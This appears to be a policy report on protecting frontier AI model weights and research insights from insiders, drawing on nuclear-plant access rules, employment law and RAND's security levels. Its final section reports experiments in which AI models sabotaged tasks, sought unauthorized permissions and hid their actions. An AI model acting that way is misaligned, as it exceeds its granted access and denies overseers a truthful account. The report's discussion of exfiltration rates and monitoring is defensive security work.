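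**Criminal records.** Under California's Fair Chance Act, an employer that finds a conviction must consider how serious the offense was, how long ago it happened and how it relates to the job. If the employer plans to withdraw the offer, it must explain why and allow at least five business days for a response. Screening firms generally can't report convictions more than seven years old. These rules suit a process in which a reviewing official weighs the whole record, but they prohibit automatic rejection. California law also conflicts with part of the nuclear duty to report arrests, because an employer may ask about an arrest while the person awaits trial but generally can't hold it against them once the case ends without a conviction.

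The Americans with Disabilities Act bars medical questions and examinations before a job offer. A psychological test designed to detect mental illness counts as a medical examination. A developer that wants this assessment for tier 3 has to make the offer first and then test everyone entering the same job, not just those who seemed odd in an interview. Once someone starts work, the developer needs a job-related reason for any new examination.

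These limits affect the disclosure form in the SL5 Task Force's draft, which is modeled on the SF-86, a form that asks about mental health and past drug use. A developer would have to remove the medical questions, at least before an offer, and California restricts questions about past marijuana use. The security interview proposed for the most sensitive jobs is easier to arrange because questions about outside income or foreign officials aren't medical.

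**Polygraphs.** The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bans most polygraph testing by private employers, but it exempts government agencies and some security firms, including those that guard nuclear power facilities. It also lets an employer investigating a specific loss ask an employee it reasonably suspects to take a test. California employers can't make the test a condition of keeping the job. Google might have been able to ask Linwei Ding to take one in December 2023, but he could have refused.

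### Nationality and discrimination law

Two federal laws limit how an employer can use answers about nationality. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars discrimination based on national origin, which includes ancestry as well as birthplace. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from preferring citizens over recent permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum. It does not give the same protection to people on temporary work visas.

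A developer may decline to sponsor visas for a job, but some distinctions among visa holders are still unlawful. Hiring Brazilians on visas while rejecting equally qualified Chinese applicants on visas would invite a national-origin claim. A developer also generally can't reserve a job for US citizens on its own initiative.

Both laws have security exceptions that depend on government action. Title VII allows an employer to reject someone for failing a requirement of a national security program established under a statute or executive order. The immigration law permits citizenship requirements imposed by a law, regulation, executive order or government contract. The June letter would have given Anthropic a defense for blocking its foreign employees while the order lasted. A private scheme based on RAND's security levels would not give a developer the same defense.

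Employers with real export duties can still face legal claims over careless questions. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department allegations that it had combined export compliance checks with checks on the right to work. The department said the company had unnecessarily required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport. A developer can avoid that mistake by asking for export information on a separate form, only for jobs that involve controlled technology, and by asking every candidate for those jobs the same questions.

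### The dispute over California's disclosure rule

Some security specialists think the law gives applicants too much information. Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer, co-founded the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organization that helps companies counter economic espionage. In April 2026, he asked Congress to let technology companies check employees for foreign ownership, control or influence (Lyons, 2026, *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*). He argued that companies currently have no way to know whether a person they are hiring also draws a salary from a program tied to the Chinese military.

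Lyons objects in particular to California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA), which covers reports by outside firms on matters such as a person's character, reputation and way of life. The employer must disclose the inquiry, get the applicant's consent and let the applicant have a copy of the report. Lyons says this effectively prevents counterintelligence checks, because such an assessment "is not something that should be shared" with the applicant. He wants Congress to override the law.

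Lyons's concern is reasonable. If a foreign intelligence service had recruited the candidate, the report could reveal which of the candidate's ties the investigators had found and which they had missed, and the service could use this to prepare its next recruit better. But he gives no example of a disclosure that spoiled an investigation, and "prevents" is too strong, since ICRAA allows the check if the employer follows the procedure.

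The law is also less restrictive than his testimony suggests. It does not require advance notice when an employer is investigating suspected misconduct. Screening firms can generally withhold the names of people they interviewed. The rules for outside firms do not cover interviews by the developer's own staff, although the developer must share any court records and similar public records it collects unless the applicant waives the right to see them. California's general privacy law may also let applicants see other information that a large company holds about them, so moving the work in-house would not keep the whole file secret.

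The main argument for the applicant's right to know is that investigators can make mistakes. Many Chinese researchers share the same name when it is written in the Latin alphabet. An investigator searching for one Wei Zhang could easily attribute another Wei Zhang's work at a military university to the candidate, who may be the only person able to spot the error. If the file stays secret, the candidate won't know why they were rejected and can't correct the error, so the developer unknowingly loses a good researcher.

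The Code of Federal Regulations gives applicants for nuclear access the right to review and correct their files, even though a wrong decision could put a saboteur inside a reactor. A developer that adopted nuclear-style vetting without this right would omit one of the safeguards that accompany the intrusive checks.

As a compromise, Just Security suggests that Congress override ICRAA's procedures only for defined sensitive AI jobs. If the government helped with vetting, it could keep the secret material to itself and give the developer only a recommendation. This would protect sources, but the developer couldn't tell a solid finding from a weak tip, and the candidate couldn't respond to the evidence. Congress could instead let investigators withhold passages that would expose a source, while still telling the candidate the substance of the concern.

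A developer can vet an applicant without waiting for Congress to act. It can hire an outside firm to check past jobs, degrees and court records, and give the applicant a copy of the firm's report. Its own staff can ask the applicant directly about foreign contacts in an interview, where the applicant can explain the answers.

### Judging contacts and conduct

Just Security proposes judging people by their contacts and conduct rather than their nationality. It borrows from section 126.18 of ITAR, which lets certain foreign companies share American defense technology with employees of other nationalities. Under that section, nationality alone does not disqualify an employee. The company can rely on a security clearance from its own government or screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, including China. These contacts include regular travel there, continuing contact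 with the country's agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. An employee with such contacts is presumed to pose a risk of passing the technology on.

The provision doesn't permit a US developer to share controlled data with its own foreign staff, but the developer could use the test as a model. Just Security proposes matching the depth of review to the person's access, much as the tiers do. Most employees would need only a check of their status and of government restriction lists. People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would undergo the contacts review, and those who can move model weights would face the closest scrutiny.

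The test works less well if a developer applies it literally. Suppose three people apply for the same tier 3 job:

- A Chinese citizen calls her parents in Wuhan every week and visits them once a year. She has no money or work there.
- An American born in Ohio secretly advises a state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen for a fee.
- A naturalized American has a brother in Shanghai whose company depends on government contracts.

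A ban on Chinese citizens would stop only the first applicant. A contacts test applied literally would flag all three, because phone calls to parents count as continuing contact with Chinese nationals. A reviewer who looked at what the contacts involved would worry most about the Ohioan, who has hidden a paid relationship, and would also ask the third applicant whether anyone could use his brother's business to pressure him. Lyons' own example of a scientist paid by a Chinese program is Charles Lieber, an American chemist whom a nationality rule would have missed.

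People who put security first object that even a careful review can't rule out future coercion. The woman with parents in Wuhan could be honest today and come under pressure next year. New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026) reported that eleven senators urged the energy secretary in January 2026 to ban Chinese citizens from the national laboratories. They argued that vetting is insufficient because Chinese law forces citizens to help the intelligence services. Lyons says that Chinese citizens can be imprisoned for refusing.

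This is a good argument against relying on a single check, but a weaker one for a nationality ban. Threats usually work through relatives, property or travel, and a naturalized American with a brother in Shanghai is exposed to them too. Lyons similarly wants much tougher measures against the Chinese state but warns Congress not to target Chinese people, who are often the state's first victims. He would offer researchers under pressure a way to report it and receive protection. A developer could do the same on a small scale by promising that employees who report a threat early will not lose their jobs for doing so.

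Supporters of openness worry about driving researchers away. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, argued in March 2026 that excluding people by nationality would shrink American research and speed up China's efforts to build its own. It accepts targeted safeguards in clearly defined sensitive areas, so its position leaves room for vetting a small group. A more difficult objection is that a contacts test can work like a nationality test. Nearly everyone who grew up in China has relatives or friends there, so a test that counts those ties against them will exclude many of the same researchers as a ban. A test that excluded people of one national origin at a much higher rate could also violate Title VII, unless the developer could show that it was job-related and necessary.

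No public evidence shows whether judging people by their contacts and conduct would catch more insiders than a nationality ban. Judging contacts and conduct still seems better for developers because it can identify Americans with hidden ties and because a nationality ban by a private employer would probably be illegal. A developer should ask everyone in a tier the same questions, including people born in the United States. It should give ordinary family contact little weight by itself and much more weight to ties that are paid, official or concealed. If a loyal employee has relatives who could be threatened, narrower access or a second approver for sensitive actions may be enough.

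The developer should also check whether its reviewers apply the test fairly. It could ask staff to volunteer their national origin, keep the answers from the reviewers, and compare how often each group is refused access. If Chinese-born candidates are refused far more often than others with similar paid and official ties, the reviewers are probably judging candidates by nationality.

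## Watching people who already have access

A background check describes a person at one moment, and even someone trustworthy may change over the following years. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Power Plant Access Authorization Program* (2014), the industry's guide to the access rule, once an insider has access, a plant can prevent harm only by detecting that person or denying them the opportunity to act. Nuclear plants rely on co-workers for much of the detection, but AI developers would have to rely more on software, which makes different mistakes than people do.

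### How a nuclear plant keeps its judgment current

The industry guide describes behavioral observation as the main way to decide whether someone is still trustworthy. Everyone with access watches others and is subject to observation, and laborers and managers are trained to the same level. The training can be as simple as a video or assigned reading, but anyone who fails the examination must retrain and retake it.

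The guide lists drugs, alcohol and fatigue first among the things to look for, which may be why NRC inspectors described the training as mostly about substance abuse. Its two examples of signs of a threat to the plant are frequent unexplained absences and an unusual interest in security or operations outside a person's own work. Both are relevant to the known cases at AI developers. Linwei Ding had an intern scan his badge at Google to hide an absence. Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan used OpenAI's internal tools to research executives' meetings.

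Under the Code of Federal Regulations, people with access must report their own arrests, charges and any other legal action that could lead to jail, a court order or a court appearance. They don't have to report parking or speeding tickets. Failing to report is enough by itself to lose access.

The supervisor's annual review covers unconventional behavior, disciplinary action, colleagues' reports, and whether the worker might need medical or psychological help. A supervisor who hasn't seen enough of the worker to form an opinion must also arrange an interview.

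Criminal and credit rechecks are due every three or five years, depending on the job, and the plant needs the worker's new consent each time. The reviewing official compares the new criminal record with what the worker has reported, so the recheck also tests the worker's honesty. If a recheck for someone in the critical group is late, the plant can move that person to less critical work instead of withdrawing access.

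### What happens after a report

Suppose a maintenance worker hears a colleague asking guards which cameras are broken, and tells a supervisor. The supervisor can't drop the matter, because every report has to reach the reviewing official. The official considers the report with the rest of the colleague's file and decides what to examine again. If the colleague loses access during the investigation, they may wait a long time, because this part of the rule sets no deadline for finishing it.

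As Ding's case suggested, the main advantage of this arrangement is that one person sees all the pieces of information. AI developers could copy this part almost unchanged.

People may hesitate to report a friend, because a report can stop a colleague from working that same day. A developer can lower the stakes by separating access from employment. While the official looks into a report, a researcher could lose access to one sensitive project but keep their salary and other work. For the few people who can move model weights, though, the developer should follow the nuclear rule and suspend access whenever there is real doubt.

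AI developers can also adopt the nuclear practice of making a same-day decision about access after an arrest, provided that the official considers whether the alleged offense matters for the job and follows California's limits on using arrests.

### What remote work, flat teams and short tenures remove

Behavioral observation is meant to detect changes in behavior that could lead to harm if left unaddressed, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Access Authorization Program for Nuclear Power Plants* (2026), a draft guide that accompanies the proposed rule. Colleagues need to know how a person normally behaves to notice a change. People in a control room spend whole shifts together, but teammates who see a researcher only on two video calls a week might not realize that she is frightened, exhausted or in another country.

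The nuclear warning signs also mean less in a research company. An absence is unremarkable when people choose their own hours, and developers want researchers to take an interest in one another's work. A developer would do better to train staff to report specific acts that look wrong even when a stranger does them:

- asking to use someone else's badge, password or logged-in computer
- seeking a copy of model weights without an experiment that needs it
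- photographing a screen or whiteboard in a restricted project
- switching off logging, or asking a colleague to do so
- working secretly for another company

The first of these has a famous precedent. Buck Shlegeris, who interviewed Kelly, the retired FBI agent, recalled that Edward Snowden had asked colleagues at the National Security Agency for their passwords, saying he needed them for his job. Kelly replied that a shared password would no longer be enough, because every classified system now requires a second form of identification. The request would still be worth reporting, though, and a colleague could recognize it as easily over chat as in an office.

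Supervisors are less effective monitors in flat teams, because a manager with 20 researchers may know their results well but little about their circumstances. Many managers at a developer would therefore need to hold the interview that nuclear plants require when a supervisor has little contact with a worker. For the illustrative developer with 2,000 people in tiers 2 to 4, a 45-minute interview with each person would take 1,500 hours a year, or 15 hours for each of 100 managers, which seems manageable.

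Short tenures are harder to deal with. The industry guide requires the first supervisory review only after someone has held access for 365 days in a row. The illustrative developer hires 400 people a year into the sensitive tiers. If a fifth of them leave within a year, 80 will leave without a review. At a company that has doubled its staff in the past year, at least half the employees will not have had one. Developers should hold the first interview within three months of granting access. The manager can also use it to check whether the new employee's access matches the work.

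### Rechecks and automatic alerts

Continuous monitoring is an alternative to periodic criminal checks. The FBI's Rap Back service, for example, sends alerts when someone who has already had a fingerprint check is arrested. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft guide, plants that joined such a program could wait up to 10 years between rechecks.

The NRC would also let these plants renew their vital area lists less often. That is harder to justify, because an arrest alert doesn't show whether a worker still needs to enter a particular room. A developer that bought alerts should keep reviewing its access lists at the usual interval.

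Continuous alerts suit a company with high turnover because they start immediately, whereas many employees would leave before a five-year recheck. But plants would join through an agreement with the NRC, and AI developers have no equivalent sponsor. Developers could instead buy alerts based on court records from a commercial screening firm, with employees' permission, and ask the employee to confirm each match before acting on it. They would probably get few useful alerts. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that either Ding or Alfozan had been arrested before his employer became suspicious, and a US service would generally miss arrests abroad.

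The NRC argues for dropping repeat credit checks partly because it thinks behavioral observation identifies problems more effectively, though it gives no figures. This reasoning is less persuasive for a developer whose staff rarely see one another. Even so, the developer would probably learn more from a yearly update to each person's declaration of outside interests than from another credit report.

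### Software that learns each person's normal activity

Developers have far more detailed records of what people do on computers than of how they otherwise behave. User and entity behavior analytics software uses the computer records to learn what is normal and flag departures from it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include this software at ISL3.

The software takes in records such as logins, files opened, amounts copied and administrators' commands. It uses them to build a baseline for each user, each important system, and each service account (an account used by a program). It then compares new activity with the baseline and ranks the largest departures for an investigator. RAND's examples include a new route into a restricted project, a sudden increase in data access, and an unusual action by an administrator. The researchers recommend using the software alongside fixed rules, which trigger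 an alert for a particular act regardless of who does it.

Suppose a researcher usually opens 40 documents a day from two projects, and one night her account opens 600 from nine. She might be stealing them, but she might also have joined a new team that morning or asked an AI agent to summarize everything the company has tried on a problem. The log looks much the same in all three cases, so the investigator has to ask her manager or check whether the agent was working on an approved task.

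This kind of ambiguity is common at an AI developer. Researchers read widely, and some routinely move checkpoints, the large files that save a model partway through training. Almost everyone's activity changes before a major release, and new employees have no baseline. Kelly says that most minor security violations come from people who are just trying to get their work done. Shlegeris pointed out to him that these shortcuts make malicious activity harder to recognize.

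RAND's benchmark sets no minimum for the share of insiders the software should catch and no maximum for false alarms. A vendor's figures may not help much, because researchers often test these tools on artificial logs. Companies seldom release real ones, and confirmed thefts are rare. A tool that can pick out a scripted theft among simulated office workers may do much worse at monitoring people who copy huge files every day.

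Even a low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work. The illustrative developer's 2,000 people in tiers 2 to 4 work about 500,000 person-days a year. If the software wrongly flagged one person-day in 200, it would produce 2,500 false alerts a year, more than one per person. Investigating them at 45 minutes each would take about 1,900 hours, or nearly all of one investigator's time. The developer could afford the salary. But as with the polygraph, almost everyone flagged would be loyal, and the greater danger is that after finding hundreds of innocent explanations, the investigator would start closing alerts without looking closely.

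Raising the threshold would reduce alerts but make slow thefts easier. Ding's first upload, of 129 files, might well have stood out from his earlier activity. Over the following year he uploaded an average of about 20 files a week. If nobody had acted on the first alert, software that kept updating its baseline could have come to treat his uploads as normal. A fixed rule against sending work files to a personal account would have kept producing alerts.

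A developer can measure how well its own system works by staging thefts. Kelly's example is the US airport screening agency, which tests its staff by sending prohibited items through checkpoints. He is much more cautious about tempting randomly chosen employees to sell secrets, which raises concerns about entrapment. The developer can avoid those concerns by having authorized testers copy harmless decoy files, some quickly and some over several weeks.

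The results would still be imprecise. If the software caught 15 of 20 staged thefts, the measured detection rate would be 75%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 51% to 91%. Real insiders might also use methods that the testers hadn't considered. Even so, the developer would learn more than it could from a vendor's brochure, and it could count the false alarms from ordinary work over the same period.

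Analytics software cannot detect a theft that leaves no record. The experts RAND consulted repeatedly ranked human intelligence, which includes recruiting employees and drawing information out of them, as the most serious category of threat. They worried about leaks in casual conversation and at conferences, which may leave nothing to log.

### Limits on remote work

At ISL3, researchers can still work remotely, but only on devices that the company manages. At ISL4, they can work remotely only from approved, fixed locations that meet standards for physical security, network connections and monitoring. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe these as office locations, so an ordinary home probably wouldn't qualify. Hotels and shared coworking desks are excluded even with a secure connection. ISL5 allows no remote work on sensitive insights.

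Some government employees already work under similar rules. Kelly says he worked in the office every day of the COVID pandemic because his job required secure systems, and that he had to leave his phone outside. He calls the arrangement "brutally inconvenient".

These limits make it harder for a stranger or a family member to see a screen. They also help the software, because a login from an unexpected place stands out. They restore behavioral observation only if colleagues work in the same place. A researcher alone in an approved satellite office is in a secure room but has no colleagues there to notice that something is wrong.

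The restrictions would also drive away some of a developer's staff and make hiring harder. A developer below ISL4 could apply them to tasks instead of people. It could require anyone who copies weights or changes the controls around them to do so on site, with a colleague present. Researchers in tier 2 could do most of their work from home and come in to discuss the most sensitive projects. Regular days together on site would also give colleagues a better chance of noticing a change in one another.

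### Reading staff messages

At ISL4, RAND's benchmark goes well beyond computer activity. The security team combines records of building entries, trips to high-risk places and unusual meetings with the content of employees' communications and metadata showing who contacted whom and when.

Messages could reveal a threat that doesn't appear in file logs, for example if an employee tells a friend about a frightening phone call from home. Written requests, such as Alfozan's alleged queries to OpenAI's internal tools, can also be important evidence. But a developer can log searches for restricted information without reading private conversations between colleagues.

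Routine reading of messages would probably catch few professional spies. Shlegeris learned that FBI insiders who sell secrets try hard to conceal their identities, and such people would be very unlikely to discuss their plans on the company's chat system. Loyal employees who disliked the monitoring might move their conversations to personal phones. The company could then no longer monitor those conversations, and some sensitive technical discussion would take place on less secure devices.

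Monitoring work messages is a considerable intrusion on privacy because they contain illnesses, family problems and complaints about managers. A security team could also misuse them to identify critics. The effect on morale is hard to predict, but monitoring could directly weaken behavioral observation. An employee who knows software reads every message may stop telling colleagues about a debt or a threat, and those colleagues are the people most likely to help or report the problem.

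Below ISL4, developers should not routinely read message content. An investigator with specific grounds to suspect a named person could read that person's work messages for a limited period if someone outside the security team approved. A developer that needs ISL4 protection could read more of the messages of people in the top two tiers, as long as it told them beforehand what it would read. It should not monitor personal accounts.

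### Combining managers, narrow logs and help

The most promising substitute for nuclear-style observation is regular contact with a manager and detailed logs of a few sensitive actions. Managers should speak privately with everyone in tiers 2 to 4 at least twice a year, including at least once in person. They could ask whether the employee's access still fits the work, whether anyone has approached the employee in an unusual way, and whether anything is making the job difficult, but they should not try to diagnose anyone.

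The logs should cover every copy of the weights, every change to permissions or safeguards, large exports from sensitive projects, and requests to AI agents for restricted material. An investigator can compare each action with an approved task, which is usually easier than judging whether someone's whole day looks strange. If each of the illustrative developer's 25 people in tier 4 copied weights twice a month, there would be 600 copies a year. Checking each for five minutes would take 50 hours, so a person could examine every one. Administrators must not be able to edit or delete logs that record their own actions.

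A small team should see the managers' concerns, the badge records and the logs together, and pass serious doubts to the reviewing official. Kelly recommends that this team be somewhat independent of the main security department, much as a company separates its audit committee from management. The US government began requiring insider-threat programs across its agencies after Chelsea Manning gave classified files to WikiLeaks. Snowden's leak came while agencies were still carrying out these reforms, so it doesn't show how well the finished programs work.

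People also need a way to ask for help before they become a risk. The nuclear industry's questionnaire, for example, asks whether an applicant has had to follow a treatment plan for substance abuse, but the Nuclear Energy Institute exempts people who sought treatment themselves, so a worker who gets help early has less to fear from that question.

A developer could offer confidential counseling, emergency loans, and a security contact for anyone who receives a threat or a suspicious offer. It could also move an affected employee to less sensitive work on full pay until the problem is under control. Counselors would have to explain at the start that they can't keep a planned theft secret.

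Honest mistakes call for similar treatment. Kelly admits he has fallen for a phishing test, a fake malicious email that an employer sends to its own staff. He has never heard of anyone losing a job for failing one, and the usual response is more training. If a researcher copies a restricted file to the wrong place and reports it that afternoon, the security team should help her remove it and find out why the mistake was so easy to make. If the company punished her, the next person to make such a mistake might not report it, leaving the file where others could take it.

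## Limiting what one authorized person can take

A developer has to plan for misjudging someone, however carefully it vets and watches its staff. Sella Nevo, lead author of *Securing AI Model Weights*, gave an example in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He imagined a chief executive who gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98% sure that each would never leak them. If the employees act independently, the chance that at least one leaks the weights is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Nevo doubted that any chief executive could be that sure of 50 people.

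The 98% is an assumption, but the same calculation shows how much the number of people matters:

| People with full access | Chance of a leak if each is 98% safe | Chance of a leak if each is 99.9% safe |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 98% | 18% |
| 50 | 64% | 5% |
| 25 | 40% | 2.5% |

Nuclear plants can withdraw a person's badge, but they also have physical checks against theft. Staff can count fuel assemblies, weigh nuclear material and compare the results with their records, and a detector at the gate can pick up radiation from something hidden in a bag. An inventory would not reveal a theft of model weights, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original. A developer therefore has to prevent the copying or slow it down enough for someone to notice.

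### Fewer ways to reach the weights

The first step is to keep the weights in a few places, because one forgotten copy on a poorly protected server would defeat the controls on all the others. At SL2 and above, RAND (2024) recommends storing weights only on servers. From SL3, the first level meant to stop insiders, it also recommends keeping every copy in a small number of centrally managed locations and not letting researchers make more for convenience.

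Researchers still have to use the model. RAND describes three ways to let them do so without giving them a file they can easily take:

- **Fixed functions.** Researchers send inputs and receive the model's outputs through software that the security team has checked. This suits ordinary use and some kinds of training.
- **Their own code, with capped output.** Researchers can run almost any experiment on a secure server, but only a small amount of data can leave it.
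- **An isolated room.** Researchers can work with the weights freely on computers that have no outside connections, and nobody may carry electronic devices in or out.

RAND would let at most 100 people use the second method, 50 use the third, and 20 copy the weights. The illustrative developer with 4,000 employees has 25 people who can move weights, slightly more than the last limit. It also has 175 researchers who run experiments without copying the weights. If they all need to run their own code, at least 75 would have to use the fixed functions or the isolated room instead.

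Some of the experts RAND consulted insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Software that lets researchers run experiments without reading the weights could narrow this disagreement, because those researchers would no longer count toward the total. But RAND notes that popular tools for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, require full access to the weights. A developer that restricted access before replacing these tools would slow some of its own safety research.

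### Approval by two people

Some people must be able to copy weights, but a developer can require a second person to agree before they do. At SL3, RAND would require several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, to approve each full copy. It would also require two people to approve any change to sensitive code, because someone who could rewrite the software around the weights could remove the limits it enforces.

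The benefit is large if the approvers are independent. If each of 25 people has a 2% chance of being willing to leak the weights, the chance that at least one would is 40%. The chance that at least two would is about 9%, and those two would still have to find each other and agree to cooperate. Approaching a colleague is risky because the colleague may report it.

An honest approver can still be deceived or approve requests without reading them. The developer should therefore have its system choose the approver, preferably from another team, and show that person which model would be copied, where it would go, and which approved task requires it. The developer can also occasionally submit an unjustified request to see whether the approver refuses it.

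At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the software that controls access to the weights. This gives other staff time to object and stops an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers from proposing and approving a change overnight. Because the delay would be harder to accept during an outage, a developer could prepare a few emergency changes in advance, none of which would allow anyone to copy the weights.

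### How long a theft would take

Model weights are large files, so a developer can make them slower to steal by limiting how fast data leaves the systems that hold them. Suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second could move it in about 4.4 hours, so a thief could finish overnight. At 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, the same transfer would take about 185 days.

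A thief might not need the whole file, however. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but a version with only 4 bits per weight can still perform well. RAND adds that even a quarter of some models might provide dangerous capabilities. The table shows what this does to the time needed, including at 400 kilobytes an hour, a cap that RAND gives as an example:

| Cap on outgoing data | Full file (2 TB) | 4-bit version (500 GB) | A quarter of the 4-bit version (125 GB) |
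|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 12 days |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 570 years | 143 years | 36 years |

RAND advises developers to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of the actual file size. On that assumption, a cap of 1 megabit per second would delay a thief by less than 19 days, but the much lower cap would still work.

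The cap also has to apply to all researchers combined. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could receive a quota of 1 gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. One dishonest researcher would need almost 42 years to take the 4-bit version, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take it in ten months. RAND's other example of a limit is 1% of the weights a year, which for this model would be 20 gigabytes. The combined quota of 600 gigabytes a year is 30 times that.

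A delay helps only if someone catches the thief in that time. Google took 19 months to discover Linwei Ding's first upload, long enough to move the 2-terabyte file three times over at 1 megabit per second. The developer therefore needs an alarm that goes off well before a useful amount of the file has left, and someone with the authority to cut the connection.

The delay a developer needs depends on what it fears. A competitor may have little use for a two-year-old model. Nevo was more worried about someone using a stolen model to do something terrible, and the existence of newer models doesn't reduce that danger.

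Caps are hardest to apply to the systems that serve customers. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* explains that weights have to be online and decrypted to be useful. Suppose customers together receive 10 million tokens (fragments of words) a second, at about four bytes each. The legitimate answers alone would total 2 terabytes every 14 hours. A low cap on total traffic would shut down the product, so the developer has to ensure that these systems can send out only answers, and has to limit how much any one account receives.

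A network cap also doesn't stop someone from removing the hardware, and a drive that holds 2 terabytes fits in a pocket. The nuclear methods work again here, because a developer can number its drives, count them and search people at the door. It should also encrypt the drives and keep the keys elsewhere, so that a stolen drive is useless by itself.

RAND's experts disagreed strongly about output caps. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to combine with legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. The calculation supports the first group for research systems that hold very large models and don't need to send out much, and the second group where large transfers are routine. RAND also warns that caps may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. A 20-gigabyte model would cross a 1-megabit-per-second connection in less than two days.

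### What developers say they use

Anthropic has given the clearest public account of a cap. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* (May 2025) describes more than 100 security controls for ASL-3, the company's third safety level. They include approval by two people for access to weights and "preliminary" limits on outgoing data. Anthropic expected to lower these limits over time until stealing weights undetected would be very difficult, which implies that they weren't yet low enough. It also found that imposing the limits forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which would benefit any developer even if its first cap were too high.

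Anthropic listed more sophisticated insider threats among the areas it still had to improve. Its policy excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the scope of ASL-3, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*. Meeting the ASL-3 standard therefore would not by itself show that a developer could withstand these insiders, who are among the people an access authorization program most needs to stop.

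OpenAI requires several people to approve access to research storage that contains weights, according to its *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*. The permission lasts for a set period, like the nuclear access list that managers renew every 31 days, but it expires automatically if no one renews it. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reported that the company also says it uses controls on outgoing data.

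Neither company's account gives the size of its cap or the number of people who can copy weights. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a theft would take hours or years. Publishing the exact cap might help a thief plan, but a developer could let an independent auditor check the cap and publish only the minimum time a theft would take.

### Dividing up insights

Capping data transfers does not protect insights, because they take up so little data. A training recipe written in 2 kilobytes of text could be sent in 18 seconds under RAND's cap of 400 kilobytes an hour, and a researcher could also explain it in person. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, which underlies most current language models, could leak in a conversation at a party.

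People can take whatever they remember, so a developer can use compartmentalization to limit what they learn. Suppose the illustrative developer's 1,350 people in tier 2 work on 30 sensitive projects, and one person in 1,000 would leak whatever they knew. If everyone can see every project, there is a 74% chance that at least one person leaks, and that person could give away all 30 projects. If each person sees only three projects, about 135 people know about each project, and the chance that a given project leaks falls to about 13%.

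The chance that something leaks is still 74%, because the developer employs the same people. Compartments reduce the loss from each leak. They also make spying harder, since a state that wants the whole research program has to recruit people in many projects.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest several possible boundaries, such as between new model designs and methods of processing training data, or between a company's current abilities and its future research plans. The best boundaries are ones that few people need to cross every day. At ISL3, each compartment has a code name, a list of members and its own nondisclosure agreement. At ISL4, each has separate encryption keys, so that someone who takes over one compartment's servers can't read another's files. Copies of the most important documents carry a mark unique to the recipient, which can help identify who leaked a document unless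 the leaker describes the contents in their own words.

OpenAI has tried a version of this, called "tenting", which isolates projects. The practice was reported in 2025, but the company had already used it for its o1 model in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE. Only people admitted to a project could see its code and data or join its discussions. One unnamed person said that at first "you either had everything or nothing", but that over time the company got better at admitting people to only the projects they needed.

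The restrictions reportedly made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. This account and former employees' complaints about OpenAI's shared repository could both be true if the company restricted access to its most important projects and left much of the rest open.

Nobody has published a measurement of how much compartments slow research. Some of the lost time is easy to estimate. If each of the 1,350 people asked for something from another project once a month, and a colleague spent half an hour preparing each answer, this would take 8,100 hours a year, about the working time of four people. Researchers would probably lose more time waiting for the answers. The largest loss may come from two researchers never discovering that their results belong together, which nobody could count.

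Compartments can also make sabotage easier to hide. Fewer colleagues read each piece of code, so fewer can notice that someone has weakened a safety test. A developer should admit at least one reviewer from outside the team to every project that could change a model's training or safeguards.

The experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agreed that protecting insights requires compartments, and largely agreed on the measures at the lowest two levels, but they disagreed about the expensive ones. Those from intelligence mostly considered soundproofed and electronically shielded rooms essential against a leading state, while some from ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether the rooms were necessary or worth the money. Both sides generally accepted that the measures most disruptive to research were needed to protect insights and would slow the work, but they disagreed about whether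 a particular company's insights justified the disruption.

A developer could reserve strict compartments for the few insights that would save a rival years of work, and use simple project lists for the rest. It should also promise a quick decision, perhaps within two working days, when someone asks to join a project. If official requests take weeks, researchers will ask their friends for the information instead, and the developer will have no record of who knows what.

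### AI agents with an employee's permissions

Many employees now give tasks to AI agents, which can search files, write code and run experiments using the employees' permissions. The nuclear rule and most government policies on insiders were written for people. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI model should count as a possible insider if it has authorized access and could use it to cause harm, whether by mistake or in pursuit of a goal nobody intended. The paper is about government agencies, but an agent inside an AI developer meets the same two conditions.

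Pistillo and colleagues draw their evidence that models might misuse access mostly from experiments in which models sabotaged tasks, tried to gain permissions they weren't given, and hid what they had done. They acknowledge that behavior in a contrived test doesn't show what a model will do in real use. The case for limits holds either way, because an agent can also put a restricted file in the wrong place by mistake.

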